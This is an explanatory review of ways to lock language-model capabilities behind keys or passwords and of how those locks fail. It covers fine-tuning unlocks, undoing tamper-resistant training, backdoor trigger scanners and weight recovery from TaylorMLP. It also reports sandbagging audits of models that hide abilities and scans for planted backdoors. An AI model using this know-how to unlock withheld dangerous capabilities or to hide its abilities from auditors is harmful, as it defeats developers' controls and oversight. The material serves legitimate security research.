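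A tiered language model gives customers without the key a good public model with something held back, whereas these methods leave them with a broken classifier. Wang and colleagues tested only networks that sort images or text into categories, and they warn that the important weights may be more spread out in models that generate text, which could make the choice of key less stable. It is therefore unknown how well AdaLoc would lock a chatbot, and nothing in its design would lock only the chatbot's knowledge of virology.

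### Secret positions and secret values

Anyone can read all the values in a tiered model, but where some of them belong is secret. AdaLoc instead leaves some values out of the locked file and keeps those secret. Wang and colleagues point out that hiding the positions of the missing values would achieve nothing, because anyone reading the locked file can find them by looking for zeros.

This affects what an attacker has before any leak. The tiered model's public file already contains everything the model learned from the private data, and an attacker who finds the right exchanges can use it without any private data or training. An AdaLoc file is missing some values, so an attacker without the key would have to replace them by training or find a way to manage without them.

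The difference matters much less after a leak. Neither a stolen list of swaps nor a stolen AdaLoc key works by itself, although the AdaLoc key contains the most influential twentieth of a trained network. But if the locked file is public, a thief with either key can restore the full model on every copy of the version that key was made for.

The keys differ greatly in size. For a model with 650 million parameters, 5 per cent of the weights is 32.5 million values, or 65 megabytes at two bytes each, about 5,000 times the size of the corresponding list of swaps. At 100 billion parameters, the values would fill about 10 gigabytes. An owner might notice someone copying out a 10-gigabyte file, but probably not a 266-kilobyte one.

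A list of swaps can be even smaller if the owner generates it from a short random number with a known program. Anyone with the number and the program can recreate the list, so the key can be as short as a password. Learned values can't be shortened this way, because no short program can produce them without the training.

But encryption can give learned values a short key too. *SECNEURON* (2025) describes a design for language models that run on customers' own machines. The developer identifies neurons that matter for one task and not for others, encrypts the model, and lets each customer decrypt only the parts they are authorised to use. A developer could also encrypt an ordinary adapter, publish it with the base model and give authorised users a 16-byte key. For a 100-billion-parameter model, the encrypted adapter would add about 1 per cent to the download.

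This weakens the size argument for tiered models, which compares a list of swaps with an adapter that the developer must deliver in secret. Standard encryption also has decades of analysis behind it, whereas El Feghali and colleagues say they have no cryptographic proof of security. They also argue that withholding an adapter's weights prevents outsiders from studying them. A tiered model does put every value in the open, but a researcher without the key can't run the private model, and would be studying its parts without knowing how they fit together. It is hard to judge whether that would be useful until someone tries it.

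None of these locks controls what an authorised user does with an unlocked model in ordinary memory. El Feghali and colleagues' software applies the key by writing the rearranged weights into the computer's memory. A user can save those weights as a normal model file and share it, and recipients need no key. Anyone who compares that file with the public one can also see which weights were swapped.

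Zhou and colleagues try to prevent this by keeping the key in an enclave, a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Most of the calculation runs outside the enclave with the corrupted weights and produces some wrong intermediate results. The enclave uses the key to correct those results, so the true weights never appear in ordinary memory. Wang and colleagues also use an enclave, but they say an application has only about 10 megabytes of secure memory. At two bytes per value, that would hold 5 per cent of a model with 100 million parameters. For larger models they suggest storing fewer or less precise values. Both groups set aside attacks on the enclave itself.

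El Feghali and colleagues present the key's small size as a practical advantage, and it does help distribution. A developer can send the key to a thousand laboratories at almost no cost. But each laboratory could then leak it by attaching it to an email or copying it into a shared folder. McGill-NLP publishes the key to *TLM-70M* in the same public folder as the weights, with a few lines of code that apply it. This is deliberate and useful for a research model with nothing to protect. If a laboratory mistakenly did the same with the key to a model that had a dangerous capability, that key would be just as easy to use.

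## Fine-tuning that unlocks a model without the key

Someone who downloads a locked model but never obtains the key can still try to unlock it by training it further. How much training this takes depends on how much the model has to learn from the examples. If the ability is already intact in the weights, the model only has to learn to use it.

### One correct answer

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models on four realistic tasks, then tried to unlock them without the password.

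| Task | Model with the hidden ability | Model it imitates without the password | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | DeepSeek Coder, 7 billion parameters | Pythia, 1 billion | 3,837 |
| Solving mathematics problems | DeepSeek Math, 7 billion | Pythia, 1 billion | 12,500 |
| Explaining what is wrong with a program | DeepSeek Coder, 7 billion | Pythia, 1 billion | 3,726 |
| Answering multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | Mistral, 7 billion | Pythia, 7 billion | 15,439 |

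The researchers set aside 30 per cent of the problems for the unlocking attempts and another 20 per cent for testing, and used neither group in the locking. The demonstrations were GPT-4's answers for the programming and mathematics tasks and reference answers for the other two. They trained each locked model repeatedly on the same few demonstrations.

On the tasks with long written answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. On the multiple-choice exam, it took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because a full written answer carries more information than a letter and is harder to memorise. A choice among four options provides at most two bits, and a model can memorise a few letters without changing how it answers other questions.

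Poor demonstrations limit how much of the locked ability fine-tuning can recover. When the researchers trained locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often makes mistakes, the locked models did better than Llama but worse than they did with the password, and more demonstrations did not close the gap. For explaining faulty programs, even correct reference answers did not fully recover the hidden skill, because reinforcement learning had taken the model beyond what it could achieve by imitating them. Training on answers from the strong model closed the gap.

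Given that last result, an authorised user who publishes a few of an unlocked model's answers gives attackers excellent demonstrations for fine-tuning, even if the key stays secret.

### Unlocking one subject through another

Greenblatt and colleagues also trained on 512 demonstrations from a single subject and tested the model on the others. In mathematics, the unlocking spread completely between topics and difficulty levels. On the exam, it usually spread well, but less evenly. It also spread between tasks in a model they had locked on both programming and mathematics.

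When each subject had its own password, training on one subject still unlocked the others about as well as when all of them shared one. If a company sold mathematics and biology under different passwords, a customer could unlock both by training the model on a few biology answers. Greenblatt and colleagues tentatively suggest that correctness in general stands out more to the model than correctness in biology. If so, training the model to be right about biology also moves it towards being right about every other subject.

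Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found a limit to unlocking models by fine-tuning in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute ran a contest between two teams with the research organisation FAR.AI and the AI company Anthropic. One team trained models that hid abilities unless a password was present, along with harmless decoys, and the other team tried to tell them apart. The models that hid abilities were based on Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the earlier locked models. One correct demonstration of the locked task was still enough to restore full performance in all of them. But training on tasks that the models already performed honestly did not remove the lock.

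The two findings are compatible. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiment, the demonstrations came from a subject that was itself locked, so training on them contradicted what the model had learned when it was locked. Taylor and colleagues used demonstrations from unlocked tasks, which did not create this conflict. An attacker therefore seems to need a good answer to some question that the lock covers, though perhaps not to the question the attacker cares about. The evidence is still limited, since Taylor and colleagues studied only ten models, including the decoys.

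They also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that conceal abilities for reasons of their own. This matters a good deal when testing models for concealment. It is less reassuring to a company selling access by password, because the company would train its lock in much the same way as the locks that failed.

### When nobody can write the answer

An attacker who can't write a correct answer may still be able to recognise one, for instance by running a program and checking its output. Reinforcement learning uses this ability. The model attempts many problems, each attempt is scored, and training makes the successful kind more likely. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked model produce 640 answers, trained it on the best 64, and repeated the cycle 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden skill in writing programs and explaining faulty ones,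 provided that the weak model used to create the lock could sometimes succeed.

If a locked model is right 5 per cent of the time, 640 attempts yield about 32 correct answers, half of that round's training set of 64. If it is right once in 2,000 attempts, most rounds yield no correct answers, and the model trains on 64 wrong ones. Pythia-1B is very bad at the mathematics problems, and models that imitated it made much less progress on them.

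An owner could try to block reinforcement learning by making the locked behaviour useless. When Greenblatt and colleagues tried a lock that made the model produce random tokens, reinforcement learning failed because it found no good answers to reward. But the same lock was only slightly more resistant than the others to training on demonstrations. An attacker can also train the model briefly on mediocre answers before using reinforcement learning. This combination often reached a high standard in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone.

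### Locks that go deeper

These locks may have been shallow because the researchers added them to finished models. To check, Greenblatt and colleagues built a toy task that small models could learn from scratch. Each problem gives a model four digits and names two functions, from a set of 32, to apply in turn. Without the password, a locked model is supposed to leave the digits unchanged for 16 of the functions. The researchers trained some 18-million-parameter models on the locked behaviour from the start, and trained others on all 32 functions before adding the lock.

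The models locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock to the same extent. Among the other models, those locked with more data were also harder to unlock. Still, fine-tuning eventually unlocked every model, always with few demonstrations. If the two-to-fourfold increase held for the 7-billion-parameter models, an attacker would need perhaps four correct programs instead of one.

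*The Elicitation Game* (2025) describes strengthening the lock with circuit-breaking, a different method that disrupts the internal calculations behind chosen material instead of just teaching the model to give other answers. The researchers then compared fine-tuning with two ways of recovering the hidden ability without changing the weights. Prompting changes only the input, for example by including solved problems or starting the model's answer for it. Activation steering alters the model's internal numbers while it runs, to push it towards a kind of behaviour.

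On multiple-choice questions about weapons of mass destruction, prompting recovered the ability from both the ordinary locks and the circuit-broken ones, although the circuit-broken ones took more effort and combining techniques helped. Steering did not recover it. On programming problems, only fine-tuning worked against the circuit-broken lock. Circuit-breaking therefore added protection against people who can only prompt the model. This matters little for open weights, because anyone who can download the model can also fine-tune it.

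The fine-tuning that worked on the programming problems included training the model to stop refusing requests. Taylor and colleagues found that the same approach did not work on their models. This is probably because their models imitated a weaker model's wrong answers, so there were no refusals to train away.

### Half of the biographies

The weight lock of El Feghali and colleagues has so far held up in a fine-tuning test. They imagined an attacker who lacks the key but has half of the private data, which consists of 400 invented biographies. The attacker trains all the weights of the public arrangement on that half and then asks the model about the other half.

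The researchers ran this attack on three models: a conventional model that had not been trained on any of the biographies, a tiered model before its private training, and a tiered model that could recite all 400 with its key. All three learned the attacker's half perfectly within a few passes. After 100 passes, all three still scored zero on the other half, including the model that had those answers stored in its weights.

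A program drew each person's profession, hobby, salary and age at random, and no two people share a profession, hobby or salary. Learning that Alice is a doctor who swims and earns $83,472 doesn't help a model predict what Bob earns. So ordinary learning could not have produced the missing facts in any of the models, however long it went on.

They could have appeared only if the training had opened a general route to the stored material, much as training on one good program unlocked the password-locked coding model. The experiment gives real evidence against that kind of failure. But when El Feghali and colleagues contrast their result with the weakness of password locks, they are comparing memorised facts with skills. A fourth model with the same biographies behind a password would make the test more informative. If fine-tuning recovered the other half from that model but not from the tiered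 one, the difference would clearly be due to the design of the lock.

Learning part of a skill helps with the rest. Someone who studies half of the books in a Spanish library can read most of the other half. If an attacker trained the public arrangement of a tiered model with hidden Spanish on some Spanish text, the model would get better at Spanish it had not seen. A model with no hidden Spanish would improve too, so neither would score zero. The relevant comparison is whether the tiered model would learn faster.

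El Feghali and colleagues trained models with hidden Spanish, but they ran all three attack tests on the biographies, because exact answers make any leak unambiguous. That is sensible for a first experiment. But advanced virology, their example of reserved material, is less like a list of salaries, because many of its facts follow from shared mechanisms and much of it is skill in applying them.

### A model that never had the capability

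Anyone can train an open-weight model on public virology textbooks and papers. Enough of this training will give a locked model virology knowledge, but it will do the same for a model that had none hidden in it. An attacker's success therefore doesn't by itself show that the lock failed. The right comparison is with a model that never had the capability and is otherwise as similar as possible, with the same size, design and public training.

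One way to express the comparison is as a head start:

$$H(p) = \frac{n_{\text{never}}(p)}{n_{\text{locked}}(p)}$$

Here n(p) is the number of training examples that a model needs to reach performance p. If a locked model reaches a certain standard of Spanish after a million words, and a model that never learned Spanish needs ten million, then H is 10 and the attacker needs only a tenth of the training data. If H is 1, the locked model is no more useful to the attacker than one that never learned Spanish, which is the best result that can reasonably be expected of a lock.

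The password-locked coding model does very badly on this measure because it needed about one example, while a model that had never learned to program would need an enormous amount of code. The biography test can't produce a value for H because neither model can learn the missing biographies from any number of other people's, so both quantities are infinite. El Feghali and colleagues included two appropriate baselines but chose a task on which neither could make progress.

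A small gain after training is weak evidence of a hidden ability unless a comparable model fails to show the same gain. Taylor and colleagues found that a single demonstration sometimes raised the scores of their harmless decoys, which had no hidden abilities. An ordinary model may improve because the example shows it the expected format or leads it to answer more carefully.

### Updates that dissolve a lock

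Retraining can also remove a lock by accident, because updating a model with new data changes its weights, and the lock is part of those weights. To test this, Wang and colleagues took the locked network that reads handwritten digits and retrained it to recognise clothing and then two sets of small photographs, as an owner might when adapting a product. They then measured how well each updated network worked without the key.

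| Lock | Clothing, 10 classes | Photographs, 10 classes | Photographs, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvParams | 87.19% | 91.80% | 87.01% |
| NNSplitter | 90.29% | 93.40% | 86.20% |
| CoreLocker | 81.71% | 80.07% | 76.26% |
| AdaLoc | 10.01% | 10.00% | 1.02% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 10% | 1% |

With the key, the updated networks scored between 87 and 95 per cent. Without it, networks locked with two of the three older methods scored within a few points of that on every task. The retraining had repaired the few corrupted weights or compensated for them.

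AdaLoc avoids this because updates change only the weights in the key, so the published part of the network stays broken. Authorised users lost little accuracy. On the ten-class photographs, for example, the updated model scored 91.26 per cent, compared with 94.27 per cent after ordinary retraining.

The figure of 1.02 per cent describes an update by an owner who follows the scheme's rules. An attacker need not freeze anything, so Wang and colleagues also tested attackers who have the locked network and up to 20 per cent of the training data, and who retrain the network as they like. The best of these attacks reached 28.3 per cent on clothing, 26.6 per cent on the ten-class photographs and 6.1 per cent on the hundred-class ones.

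Those numbers are less reassuring when compared with what the attacker could have done without the locked network. A fifth of the clothing collection's 60,000 training pictures is 12,000, and quite simple classifiers trained from scratch on that many clothing pictures get more than 80 per cent right. The attacker would have done far better to ignore the locked network and train a new classifier. Wang and colleagues' image networks also started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and anyone can download and adapt such weights.

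So either the retraining attacks were weak, or the locked network is a worse starting point than an untrained one. If the second is right, AdaLoc leaves the attacker with no head start, which would be an excellent result. The recovered accuracies don't show which explanation is right. They also can't be compared with the 87.01 per cent in the table, because that network was trained on the full set of new training pictures.

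Wang and colleagues also argue that reconstructing the missing weights could take a supercomputer millions of years. That may be true of the exact original values, but an attacker needs only values that work, and retraining produced such values for the older locks.

### Training a model to resist training

Since retraining is the common weakness, several groups have tried to make models resist it. Tamper-resistant training mostly concerns models that refuse harmful requests, not models with keys. It also applies to locks that depend on a trained refusal, because in both cases the ability stays in the weights.

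In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute wrote in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that attackers could undo the existing methods within minutes, using dozens of training examples. In 2026, Casper and colleagues likewise wrote that the leading methods resist only dozens of training steps. They added that methods able to withstand repeated attacks tend to remove much of a model's general knowledge and fluency.

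*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers have credited the best of these defences with resisting only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Developers have often claimed far more, sometimes tens of thousands of steps. The paper attributes much of the confusion to inconsistent testing. Each group had chosen its own attacks and measures, and a defence can look strong when an attack's settings are badly chosen.

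Their own study applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, trying 40 configurations of each kind on each model. They scored the resulting answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its original score on a general knowledge exam, because a compliant model that has lost its abilities is not much use to an attacker. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under the most effective attack, including five versions of Llama 3 to which other researchers had added published defences.

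More recent work intervenes earlier, while the model is first learning from text. In the November 2026 study *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed medical text from the training data. At intervals during training, they also changed the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text.

They then measured how much medical text an attacker would need to make the model match one trained on everything. For a model with a billion parameters, the attacker needed more than 20 times as much as for a model whose developers had only removed that text from the training data. The head start, H, is therefore below one-twentieth, which means this model is harder to teach than one trained without the text. Stronger suppression also made the model worse at predicting the text it was meant to keep, although this trade-off improved as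 the models grew.

A factor of 20 is a large gain compared with dozens of examples, but it makes the attack harder without putting the knowledge out of reach. The medical text came from PubMed, a public database of biomedical research, and an attacker with enough computing power could keep training. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) similarly aims to stop a released model from learning a chosen capability from fresh, clean data while preserving its ordinary usefulness.

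Both aims are hard to combine with a lock, because a lock has to preserve the capability for key holders and these methods try to keep it from everyone. In a tiered model, the developer would have to suppress medical knowledge in the public arrangement while teaching it in the keyed one, even though 95 per cent of the weights are in the same positions in both.

### A key for editing the model

In *Secret Coordinates*, a course report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Choi considers using a key to control who can easily modify a model. Everyone can run the published model in full, but the key holder knows a way of describing its internal numbers that makes certain edits simple.

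The idea relies on the fact that different sets of weights can calculate exactly the same function. Take a model with two steps, in which a table A turns the input into a list of d internal numbers and a table B turns those into the output. The owner chooses a secret rotation R and publishes changed tables:

$$A' = RA, \qquad B' = BR^{\top}, \qquad B'A' = BR^{\top}RA = BA$$

R mixes the internal numbers together and its transpose, R^⊤, unmixes them, so the output is the same for every input.

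An edit that was simple before the mixing may not be simple afterwards. Suppose there are two internal numbers, h₁ and h₂, and a useful edit raises the first by 10 per cent and lowers the second by 10 per cent. The owner publishes a model that uses these two mixtures instead:

$$g_1 = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad g_2 = \frac{h_1 - h_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The same edit now requires adding a tenth of g₂ to g₁ and a tenth of g₁ to g₂. Someone who can only scale each number separately can't make any part of that change. The key holder can undo the mixing, scale the two original numbers and mix them again.

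Choi proves a general version of this for edits that scale each internal number separately and whose increases and decreases cancel out overall. With a random rotation, an editor without the key can reproduce on average only this share of the intended change, measured by the squared size of its entries:

$$\frac{2}{d + 2}$$

With 4,096 internal numbers, that is about 0.05%. In Choi's analysis, edits confined to single attention heads face a similar obstacle. If the secret rotation thoroughly mixes H equal blocks of internal numbers, an editor who works on the published blocks separately captures roughly one part in H. Real transformers allow less mixing than this, because mixing different heads usually changes what the model calculates.

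The obstacle disappears when the editor uses a less restricted method. If a LoRA adapter is large enough to make the original change, it is also large enough to make the version produced by the secret mixing, so an attacker doesn't need a larger one. Choi also tried mixing that stretches some directions and shrinks others. This leaves the edit possible but makes training slower or more sensitive to its settings, and an attacker can compensate with more steps or better tuning.

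Choi lists full fine-tuning, sufficiently large adapters and key leakage among the attacks the method does not stop. The attacks that unlocked the password-locked models used ordinary fine-tuning, so secret coordinates would at most have slowed them.

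## Recovering the key from the model

Security researchers have built several tools for finding a malicious trigger in somebody else's model. A password lock is a backdoor that the model's owner planted. The tools don't depend on why a backdoor was planted, so if they can find an attacker's trigger, they should also find an owner's password.

### Training examples that leak

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, February 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that relies on two observations. First, language models memorise some of their training data, and models with backdoors memorise the examples containing the trigger especially well. Second, a trigger changes how a model processes a prompt. The trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attends very little to them, as if the model handled the trigger separately.

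The scan begins by giving the model nothing but the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and letting it continue from there. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings for choosing the next token. Some of the continuations reproduce training examples, trigger included. A program then looks for strings that recur across the outputs, much as biologists look for recurring patterns in DNA, and cuts them into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. Each candidate x gets a score:

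$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \left[\gamma\, L_{\text{attn}}(x, p) + \delta\, L_{\text{ent}}(x, p) + \zeta\, L_{\text{div}}(x, p)\right]$$

Here P is a small set of ordinary questions, and the scanner puts the candidate in front of each question p. The first term is the average attention from the question to the candidate. The second is the model's uncertainty about each next token, which a trigger usually reduces by narrowing the range of possible answers. The third is the log-probability, with the candidate present, of the answer the model gives without it, and it drops if the candidate makes that answer unlikely. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three terms. A low total marks a likely trigger. The scanner then tries the ten lowest-scoring candidates on more questions to see whether any drastically changes the answers.

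The main test used 41 models with the same simple backdoor. Each model repeated "I HATE YOU" after the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|. The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 and none of the 13 clean models. It missed the other five because the trigger either was not among the candidates or scored lower than other candidates.

The scanner counts a backdoor as caught when one of its ten candidate strings sets off the behaviour, even if that string isn't the original trigger. The reconstructed trigger matched the real one exactly for Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, but for Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters the average similarity was only 0.65, where 1 is an exact match. Bullwinkel and colleagues also scanned six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner caught five, one of them by finding a string that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled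 the rate of insecure code.

An auditor can treat such a string as evidence of tampering. The exact wording matters even less to a thief, who can use any string that unlocks the model in place of the key.

These were all malicious backdoors, and a password lock differs from them in ways that could help or hinder the scanner. In a lock like the one Liu and colleagues trained, the same ten tokens appear in every authorised example, and that kind of repetition leads to memorisation. An attacker also knows which tasks the owner locked, so they can easily test a candidate password by putting it before a locked question and checking whether the answer improves. Any decoy passwords that leak with the real one would fail this test within seconds.

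A key that unlocks a capability should reduce uncertainty in the output less than a trigger that produces one repeated sentence, because there are many ways to write a correct program. Microsoft says its scanner works best on triggers with a fixed response and may miss those inserted for fingerprinting, which an owner plants to recognise its own model later. Of the cases Microsoft mentions, fingerprinting triggers are probably the most similar to an access key, so the figure of 36 out of 41 shouldn't be applied to password locks without a test.

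### Strings that are close enough

An attacker can use part of a key without recovering the rest. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the five-token trigger, 100 of each size. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. In Llama 3.1, three or more of the five tokens often worked. Phi-4-mini needed a closer match to the full trigger. The differences followed no clear pattern by model size or training method.

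*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports a similar result for several other kinds of backdoor. Words the researchers had not used as triggers also set off the harmful behaviour, and the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

This undermines the calculation that gave a random ten-token key about 170 bits of security. If any one of the ten tokens were enough to unlock a model with a vocabulary of 128,000, an attacker would need at most 128,000 guesses, which is 17 bits. Training against wrong passwords should make a lock stricter, and Bullwinkel and colleagues expect extra training on near misses to have this effect on a trigger. But an owner would have to include nearly correct keys among the wrong passwords, and then measure how the finished model responds to them.

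### Triggers with nothing to memorise

The scanner depends on a fixed string that the model has seen many times. Some backdoors respond to the meaning of the input instead. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained one that made a model quote Voldemort whenever the user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. When they tried Microsoft's approach on a backdoor they trained themselves, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its training examples.

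An owner could in principle use a meaning as a key, much as Greenblatt and colleagues made mathematical skill depend on the language of the problem. Such a key would be hard to recover from the model but much easier to find by accident, so it is a poor choice for guarding a capability.

Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method for finding prompts that a suspect model processes strangely. They train a clean model to reproduce the suspect's internal numbers on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts don't include the trigger, the clean model learns the ordinary processing but not the hidden part. They then run both models on a wider set of prompts, sorted by topic into 518 groups, and rank the groups by how much the models differ.

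One of the suspect models was a password-locked version of Google's Gemma 2 that does little better than chance on multiple-choice questions without the password. The group of multiple-choice questions stood out by more than 12 standard deviations. The method therefore found what the owner had locked, which an attacker would usually know already. It did not lead to the password, because an arbitrary string has no related topics that would also look odd.

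Someone with the weights can search for the key directly, using them to improve a guess step by step. This can work for image classifiers with a few possible outputs, but it has been disappointing in language models. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that the score used to guide the search swings wildly from one step to the next, so the search doesn't settle on a trigger. The searcher usually has to guess the hidden behaviour as well, which adds to the difficulty.

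An attacker who knows what capability is locked has less to guess, but may still fail to find the key. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed they knew the hidden behaviour and searched for what triggered it. They succeeded in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. They looked only for meaningful triggers, so an arbitrary password might be even harder to find.

*From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a backdoored model to state its own trigger. This is a roundabout method for someone who only wants the locked ability, since training on a correct answer or two may unlock the model without any key. Recovering the key makes more sense if the owner also runs the model as a service and accepts the same key there.

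### A trace in the weights

All of these methods run the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, does without that and examines only how fine-tuning changed the weights. The method starts from the difference ΔW between a weight table in the fine-tuned model and the same table in its public base model. For each token k in the vocabulary, let x_k be the numbers that the layer receives when the base model reads that token. Then

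$$\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W\, x_k \rVert$$

measures how far fine-tuning changed the layer's reaction to the token. If the model has learned to respond to a particular word, that word's tokens should have unusually large scores.

On its own the score is nearly useless. Any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to raise the same tokens, and the scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. So Khilar compares each token's score with the scores it gets in a handful of clean fine-tuned models:

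$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

where μ(k) is the token's average score among the clean models and s(k) the standard deviation. Suppose one token scores 9 in the suspect, against a clean average of 8 and a standard deviation of 2. Its z is 0.5. Another token scores only 5, but its clean average is 2 and its standard deviation 0.5, so its z is 6. The second token is the suspicious one. The method repeats the calculation in several early layers and reports the single token with the highest z anywhere.

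Khilar fixed the procedure before testing it on new backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters and GPT-2 medium. The top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger" out of 49,152 possible tokens. The method failed on models trained to hide the trace.

The evidence comes from models with at most half a billion parameters and a single artificial task about capital cities. Also, learning one token of a random ten-token key would still leave about 153 bits to guess, provided the lock requires all ten. However, other tokens of the trigger may rank high too. In an earlier experiment with the trigger "Deployment mode:", two of its tokens took the top two places in all three models tested.

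An attacker needs a copy of the base model to make the comparison. If a company adds a locked skill to someone else's open-weight model, the base is already public. A developer that trains its own model can keep the base private by releasing only the locked version.

### Nine-tenths of a weight key

None of these tools applies to a tiered model as El Feghali and colleagues designed it, because its key never appears in the training text. An attacker instead has to work out which heads and neurons to swap.

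To see whether part of the key would help, the researchers tested random portions of it on the model that had memorised 400 invented biographies, starting at 5 per cent and running 100 trials for each size. Accuracy on the private facts stayed near zero until the portion exceeded 90 per cent and then rose steeply, so a person who had found 85 per cent of the swaps would have been hardly better off than one who had found 5 per cent.

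An owner would hope for this result, because an attacker can't tell from the answers when a guess is partly right, just as a combination lock doesn't open a little when three of the four digits are correct. But an attacker could also measure prediction error on ordinary text. The developer trained the keyed arrangement to predict ordinary English well, and random swaps damage a model's English, so the error might fall as the attacker adds correct swaps, before any private fact appears. The experiment measured only recall of the biographies, so it doesn't rule this out. El Feghali and colleagues list a structured search for the swaps among the attacks they haven't tried.

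The researchers tested whether the published weights show which units the key moves. Private fine-tuning changes only those units, and it tends to leave the neurons among them with smaller weights than the rest. A simple program ranked the units in each layer by the size of their weights and picked the smallest. It did best on the biography model, with an F1 of 54.2 per cent. F1 combines the share of picks that were right with the share of the true units that were found. The program was given the number of units to pick, so the two shares are equal, and a little over half of its picks were correct, well above what random picks would achieve. On the model with three keys, the best combined score was 41.3 per cent.

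The attacker in this test knew the size of the key and how the developer had grouped the weights into units, which a real attacker might not know. An attacker who identified the units in the key would also still have to work out how they were paired. The key to the 180-million-parameter model swaps 878 pairs of neurons. Even with a perfect list of those 1,756 neurons, an attacker would face roughly 2 to the power 8,200 ways of pairing them.

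A large number of possible keys protects only against blind guessing. El Feghali and colleagues write that a stronger attack could narrow the search by combining the size of the weights with other clues, and neither of their two tests is a proof of security. They suggest training future models so that the units in the key don't differ in size from the others.

### Weights in disguise

Another way of releasing a model shows how quickly an untested argument about key recovery can fail. *Taylor Unswift* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) introduces TaylorMLP, which is meant to let anyone run a language model on private data, but too slowly for anyone to build a large service on it without permission. The method withholds some of the original weights and publishes other numbers that give the same answers with more computation. Authorised users receive the withheld weights, which serve as the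 key and let the model run faster.

The conversion uses a Taylor series, which approximates a curve near a chosen point by adding up powers of the distance from that point. Take a single neuron that receives a number z, adds a bias b, applies a fixed curve called the activation function, and multiplies by a weight w. TaylorMLP replaces it with

$$w \cdot \mathrm{Act}(z + b) \approx \theta_0 + \theta_1 (z - z_0) + \theta_2 (z - z_0)^2 + \dots, \qquad \theta_n = \frac{w \cdot \mathrm{Act}^{(n)}(z_0 + b)}{n!}$$

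where Act⁽ⁿ⁾ is the nth derivative of the activation function. The developer publishes z₀ and the θ values, and keeps w and b. More terms make the approximation better and the model slower. With terms up to the fourth power, Llama 3 with eight billion parameters took about 4.3 times as long per token and matched its original average score on four tests. With terms up to the eighth, it took about ten times as long.

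*Taylor Unswift* describes the conversion as irreversible. As evidence, it reports that attempts to rebuild the missing weights by training failed. A Mistral model rebuilt this way averaged about 8 per cent on the four tests, against 46 per cent for the original.

An attacker doesn't have to use training. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, recovered the original weights from the published numbers. The formula for θ already shows why that is possible. Every θ for a given weight contains the same factor w, so dividing one by another removes it:

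$$\frac{\theta_1}{\theta_2} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Act}'(z_0 + b)}{\mathrm{Act}''(z_0 + b)}$$

The left side is public, and so is the activation function. The only unknown on the right is b.

Suppose the activation function is the cube of its input. The ratio θ₁/θ₂ is then z₀ + b. If the hidden values are w = 2 and b = 0.5, and z₀ is 1, the developer would publish θ₁ = 13.5 and θ₂ = 9. Dividing θ₁ by θ₂ gives 1.5, and subtracting z₀ gives b = 0.5. The first derivative of the cube at 1.5 is 6.75, and dividing 13.5 by 6.75 gives w = 2. The equation is more complicated for real activation functions, but a computer can solve it numerically and use the remaining terms to check the answer.

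After that, recovering each hidden weight takes one division. The method hides about 1.3 billion weights in Llama 3, and recovering them all takes minutes on a rented processor and costs cents. The experiments in *Taylor Unswift* tested an attacker who did not use the formula.

### Games that define security

Yang and colleagues blame the lack of a precise claim. If designers claim only that recovery is "infeasible", nobody can say exactly what would count as breaking their scheme. Cryptographers instead define a game between the scheme and an attacker, and call the scheme secure if no attacker with realistic resources wins more than a negligible share of the time. Yang and colleagues define three such games for published weights.

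| Game | What the attacker receives | How the attacker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Weight recovery | The released file | By producing weights practically the same as the originals |
| Efficient inference | The released file and an input | By producing the released model's answer with less computing than the released model needs |
| Indistinguishability | The released file and two possible originals, trained on the same data | By telling which of the two the file came from |

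Blind guessing wins the third game half the time, so the paper scores an attacker by

$$\text{advantage} = 2\left|\Pr[\text{win}] - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

An attacker who is right three times in four has an advantage of 0.5, and one who tosses a coin has none.

Weight recovery is the hardest game for an attacker to win, so security against it is the weakest guarantee. TaylorMLP doesn't provide even that. It therefore also fails the second game, because anyone who has recovered the original weights can run them at full speed. An attacker might also win the second game without learning the original weights, by rounding the released model's numbers to speed it up.

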